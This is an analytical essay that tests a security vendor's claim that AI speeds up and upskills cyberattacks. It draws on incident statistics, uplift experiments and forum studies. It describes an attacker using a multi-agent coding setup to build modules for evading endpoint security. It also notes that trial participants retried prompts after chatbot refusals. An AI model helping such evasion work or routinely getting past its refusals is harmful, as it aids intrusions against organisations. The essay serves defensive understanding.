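ThreatDown claims that AI can make "every stage of an attack faster, cheaper, and more effective", and every criminal smarter. A handful of well-documented break-ins can't establish that, because investigators tend to publish the unusual ones. Wider evidence comes from security companies, which release statistics on the hundreds or thousands of break-ins they handle each year, and from researchers, who have tested how much AI helps people hack and studied what criminals write about AI.

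### The 72-minute data theft

According to Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intruders in 2025 got in and stole data within 72 minutes, a widely repeated figure, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The median time to steal data in the latest data was two days.

The fourfold change reflects a small rise in the share of very quick thefts. Unit 42 also reports that 19% of thefts took less than an hour in 2024 and 22% in 2025. At least 19% of thefts in 2024 therefore took 72 minutes or less, compared with 25% in 2025, a rise of at most six percentage points. That was enough to lower the figure for the fastest quarter from 285 minutes to 72, because only about 6% of the 2024 thefts took between one hour and 285 minutes.

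The data comes from more than 750 major incidents that Unit 42 handled between October 2024 and September 2025. About 65% of the victims had their headquarters in the United States. Unit 42 says its clients are increasingly large organisations with mature security, and that it emphasised cases that reveal new trends. The figures may therefore not apply to the mid-sized firms that ThreatDown advises.

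Unit 42 attributes the faster thefts to AI, but it did not measure AI's contribution. It concedes that much of the activity happens on attackers' own systems, "beyond our ability to directly observe". Its more direct evidence is a simulation in which staff used AI to steal data within 25 minutes. The simulation shows that AI can support a very fast attack, but better ordinary scripts or a different mix of victims could also explain the speedup between 2024 and 2025.

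Accounts of the figure tended to drop its qualifications. The company's own summary, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), gives 72 minutes for "the fastest cases" but omits the two-day median. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* also drops the "fastest cases" qualifier, and describes the earlier figure as dating from "the pre-AI era", although it dates from 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

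### Breakout times

Other companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first hacked machine to another. ReliaQuest, which monitors customers' networks, reported an average of 34 minutes for 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. CrowdStrike, a larger competitor, put it at 29 minutes, as Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026) reports. The main measurements are easy to confuse:

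| Company | What it measured | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Data theft, fastest quarter | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Breakout, average | 48 minutes | 34 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Breakout, single fastest case | 27 minutes | 4 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Data theft, single fastest case | 4 hours 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | Breakout, average | – | 29 minutes |
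| CrowdStrike | Breakout, single fastest case | – | 27 seconds |

The averages are much more informative than the record times. Feminella and Keyes (2026) say in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* that ReliaQuest's figures come from thousands of customer incidents, but each record describes only one incident. In 2024, the fastest theft ReliaQuest recorded took four and a half hours, while nearly a fifth of the thefts in Unit 42's data took less than an hour. The fall in ReliaQuest's record to six minutes is therefore weak evidence about attackers in general.

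ReliaQuest's average fell by 29%, a smaller and more believable change. Two companies with different customers both found averages of about half an hour, which also makes the figure more credible. However, breakout times exclude intruders who never reached a second machine, including any that defenders stopped on the first.

ReliaQuest attributes the faster times to AI and automation, and says 80% of ransomware groups use one or both. Automation includes ordinary scripts that copy malware to every machine on a network, which criminals had long before chatbots, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many groups use AI.

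### The Sophos case

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives direct evidence of AI use by one attacker, which it calls STAC6994. In May 2026 Sophos found malware setting off alerts on an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account. The computer belonged to the attacker, who was using Cursor, a commercial programming tool, and about 12 AI agents to develop ways of evading security software.

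One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others, another tested the malware, and the rest handled jobs such as documentation. The agents read articles by security researchers, picked out the techniques and tried to reproduce them on virtual machines, which are simulated computers. One virtual machine ran Sophos's security software, one ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had neither, for comparison. The attacker ended up with nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques.

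Sophos estimates that this preparation took days instead of weeks, based on its judgement of how long a human programmer would have needed. The estimate doesn't cover the break-ins that followed. Sophos found no AI in the malware the attacker deployed, but it linked the same operator to later ransomware attacks and data theft.

The modules may not have worked well. The agents' notes recorded many failures at first and almost universal success later, but the test data did not clearly support this. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), a Sophos researcher says hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, probably contributed to the discrepancy. The count of eighty modules therefore measures output, and nobody outside the operation knows how many could get past a working security product.

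Sophos' first account, *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, also stresses that people reviewed the results and directed the work. One part of the system, which mapped a company's user accounts, chose its actions from a fixed list. Without the attacker's files, an investigator could easily have mistaken it for an AI deciding what to do next.

### Experiments with novices and experts

ThreatDown's claim about skill is easier to test, because researchers can give AI to some people and withhold it from others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, run by researchers at RAND, a research organisation, for the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited 157 people and assigned half of them to use AI chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains,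 each a series of hacking tasks that built on one another.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. But the trial divided only 157 people by skill and access to AI, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

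AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access got a refusal, and 40% of those (about one in five of everyone with access) needed three or more further attempts to get an answer.

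The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only occasionally, to deal with a process that had stopped responding.

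By the time of the follow-up, the models were better, and an agent could carry out the commands that participants in the trial had to run themselves. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that would roughly triple it in eight months. The follow-up did not separate the effect of the better models from that of the agent.

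RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves instead of holding a second trial with novices, and no one was defending the target systems. One model also used progress an earlier model had left behind on a target, so at least part of its work was easier than a fresh attack. Even so, within a year agents could cheaply and quickly do tasks that had defeated technically trained people using chatbots. That supports ThreatDown's claim about skill much better than anything in its own report.

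A larger comparison comes from a hacking competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human teams. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69. According to Hack The Box, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

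The teams were not assigned at random, so those with AI may also have been more experienced or more committed. A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed a researcher with no hacking experience who solved four of five competition challenges with an AI agent. However, the researcher was a trained systems engineer and so already had a good deal of useful knowledge.

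### What criminals write about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to study how criminals had adopted AI, and found that it mostly helped people who were already skilled. These people used it to check code and look up commands, much as other programmers do. Beginners got little from it because they could already download finished attack scripts.

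AI had made more difference to crimes that were already highly automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also argue that the idea of an AI hacking tutor overlooks that newcomers join forums as much for company and status as for instruction. The researchers advise industry "don't panic yet" in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. They consider poorly secured AI agents at legitimate companies the more immediate danger, which supports ThreatDown's warning about shadow AI more than its warning about smarter criminals.

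A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), examined fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, and divided fraud into six stages. AI came up mainly in the stage where people acquire tools and abilities. The stages where they carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000, and AI was first mentioned in them 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. This is poor support, at least for fraud, for the claim that AI improves "every stage".

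The forum studies and the experiments reached different conclusions about who benefits, but they measured different things. The experiments gave novices a tool and a task, while novices on forums can choose an easier crime or buy a ready-made service. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, so most of the posts they studied predate the agents that solved RAND's challenges. They also deliberately left out organised crime groups and state hackers, who may use AI more and are less likely to discuss it on a forum.

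Counting how often criminals discuss AI can also overstate how much they use it. The security company Flashpoint reported a 1,500% rise in criminal discussion of AI, according to TechRadar. But people discuss a new tool when they are curious about it, when it fails and when they want to sell it. Sophos found some forum members who dismissed AI and others who feared it would take their work writing malware.

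Some incidents show AI filling a gap in someone's abilities. Unit 42 describes an employee who used the company's own AI assistant to study its internal systems and write a script to knock them offline. In another case, an unskilled thief stole sensitive data without AI but had no plan for demanding money. An AI model wrote a competent threat, which the thief, visibly drunk and in bed, read from a screen in a recorded video.

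### Phishing

ThreatDown also says AI can "outperform professional red teams at phishing". Red teams are specialists whom companies hire to imitate attackers, and phishing is tricking people with deceptive messages. The claim comes from a 2025 article by Hoxhunt, which sells training against phishing and so benefits if customers think phishing messages are getting better. The article compares AI with hired testers, but ThreatDown's readers need to know whether AI beats the messages criminals already send.

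Data from real attacks is inconclusive. Attackers got in through phishing in 22% of Unit 42's cases, the same share as through software flaws. Mandiant, whose figures Sophos quotes, found email phishing in only 6% of its cases and voice phishing, by telephone, in 11%. The two companies' figures differ so much that no single firm's cases can be assumed to be typical. Mandiant also describes a move from mass emails to personal messages that build trust, which AI is well suited to writing. Better phishing might therefore mean fewer but more successful messages, and counting emails would not reveal the improvement.

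### Volume and losses

AI can clearly help one attacker reach many victims. Sophos cites a campaign in which someone using commercial AI tools broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard a network's edge, in 55 countries within five weeks. How much AI has raised the total amount of crime is much less clear.

In Unit 42's cases, the median ransom payment rose from $267,500 in 2024 to $500,000 in 2025, but payments fell from 0.6% to 0.26% of the victim's estimated annual revenue. Dividing the payment by the percentage gives a typical paying victim revenue of about $45 million in 2024 and $190 million in 2025. This rough calculation suggests that payments rose largely because the victims in the sample were bigger. Criminals may have chosen richer targets, or Unit 42 may have attracted larger clients.

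The median also does not show how many victims paid. About 41% of the victims could restore their systems from backups without paying, and negotiators typically reduced the original demand by 61%. None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. Official totals of reported losses have the same weakness, because people who report a crime seldom know how the criminal prepared it.

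CrowdStrike reports that "AI-enabled" attacks rose by 89% in a year. But that label could cover both a criminal who uses a chatbot to translate one email and another who lets an agent run the whole break-in. The rise may also mean that investigators have become better at recognising AI.

### Why victims can't tell

A victim sees the emails, commands and malicious files that reach its network, but not how the attacker made them. A person and a model can write the same command, and the computer that runs it doesn't record which one wrote it. Sophos could describe its case in such detail only because the attacker's own files were on a machine it could examine. It concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

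Other errors push the count up. Unit 42 suspected AI in one ransomware case because the scripts had unusually thorough comments and followed templates, and in an extortion case because the criminal's replies were consistent in tone and timing. But careful programmers also write thorough comments, and an experienced extortionist may well reuse old messages. Sellers who add "AI" to their advertisements can also inflate the count.

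False alarms from AI coding agents also distort the counts. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) describes a week of Sophos data in which programmers' agents set off alarms designed to catch human intruders. An analyst who mistook such an alarm for a real intrusion would count an employee's ordinary work as an AI-run attack.

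These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Investigators probably miss a lot of minor help from AI, such as translation and code repair, because it leaves no trace. Overcounting is more likely with dramatic claims, when someone credits a fast or tidy attack to AI without the attacker's files to confirm it.

### Whether more speed changes the problem

Most of the security companies agree that the attacks use familiar methods. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, ReliaQuest says defenders need strong basic protections and more automation, not a new strategy built around AI. Sophos and Google largely agree. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which surveys research released around a large security conference in August, reaches a similar conclusion.

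Check Point Research is the main dissenter. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It accepts that attackers are using known methods but says their speed forces security teams to work differently.

This objection is sound wherever a defence depends on people acting in time. Sophos gives the example of a company whose AI recommends isolating a hacked machine within minutes, but whose rules require a formal request, a scheduled maintenance period and up to 48 hours. That company has some chance of stopping an intruder who takes two days but none of stopping one who takes 72 minutes, even if both use the same method.

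On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, responded to the speed of attacks by cutting the deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days, and gave AI as one of its reasons. Shortly afterwards, attackers exploited a flaw in a product from the software company Ivanti within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration.

An attacker's speed matters much less against preventive defences. If a login requires a physical security key, a stolen password alone won't work, however quickly the thief tries it. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps, such as badly configured systems and missing security software, helped the attacker in more than 90% of its cases. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) found that five of the main weaknesses behind incidents in 2025 were the same as the year before.

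### Monitoring around the clock

ThreatDown advises organisations to watch for intruders 24 hours a day, and the measured speeds support this even without the most extreme figures. A security team that works from nine to five is away for 16 hours each weeknight and 64 hours each weekend. An intruder who gets in on Friday evening and takes the median time of two days to steal data would have it before the team returned on Monday. An intruder among the fastest quarter could finish within a single weeknight.

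Monitoring is only useful if someone can act on what it finds. ReliaQuest says its customers took an average of 16 hours to contain an attack without automation, and four minutes with it. Sixteen hours is well within the two-day median for data theft, but far too slow to stop an intruder from reaching a second machine in half an hour. ReliaQuest sells the automation, so the comparison needs some caution. Its figure for containment without automation in 2024 was 6.3 hours. People are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so a change in the customers or the method of counting is a more likely explanation.

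Automatic containment also blocks legitimate activity by mistake, and is likely to do so with the programmers' assistants that set off Sophos's alarms. Isolating one programmer's laptop for an hour does little damage, but isolating a hospital's records system could do more harm than many intrusions. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand which machines software may isolate without a person's approval.

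For a mid-sized company, the main obstacle to round-the-clock monitoring is staffing. Covering all 168 hours of the week with one person on duty takes at least five full-time employees, and there may not be enough work to occupy them. In a two-week sample, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion recorded events to an average of fewer than 50 serious alerts per organisation, or three or four a day. Sharing analysts through an outside service, such as the one ThreatDown sells, therefore makes sense for many smaller firms. Before signing a contract, it helps to know whether the analysts may disconnect a machine themselves overnight or only email the customer.
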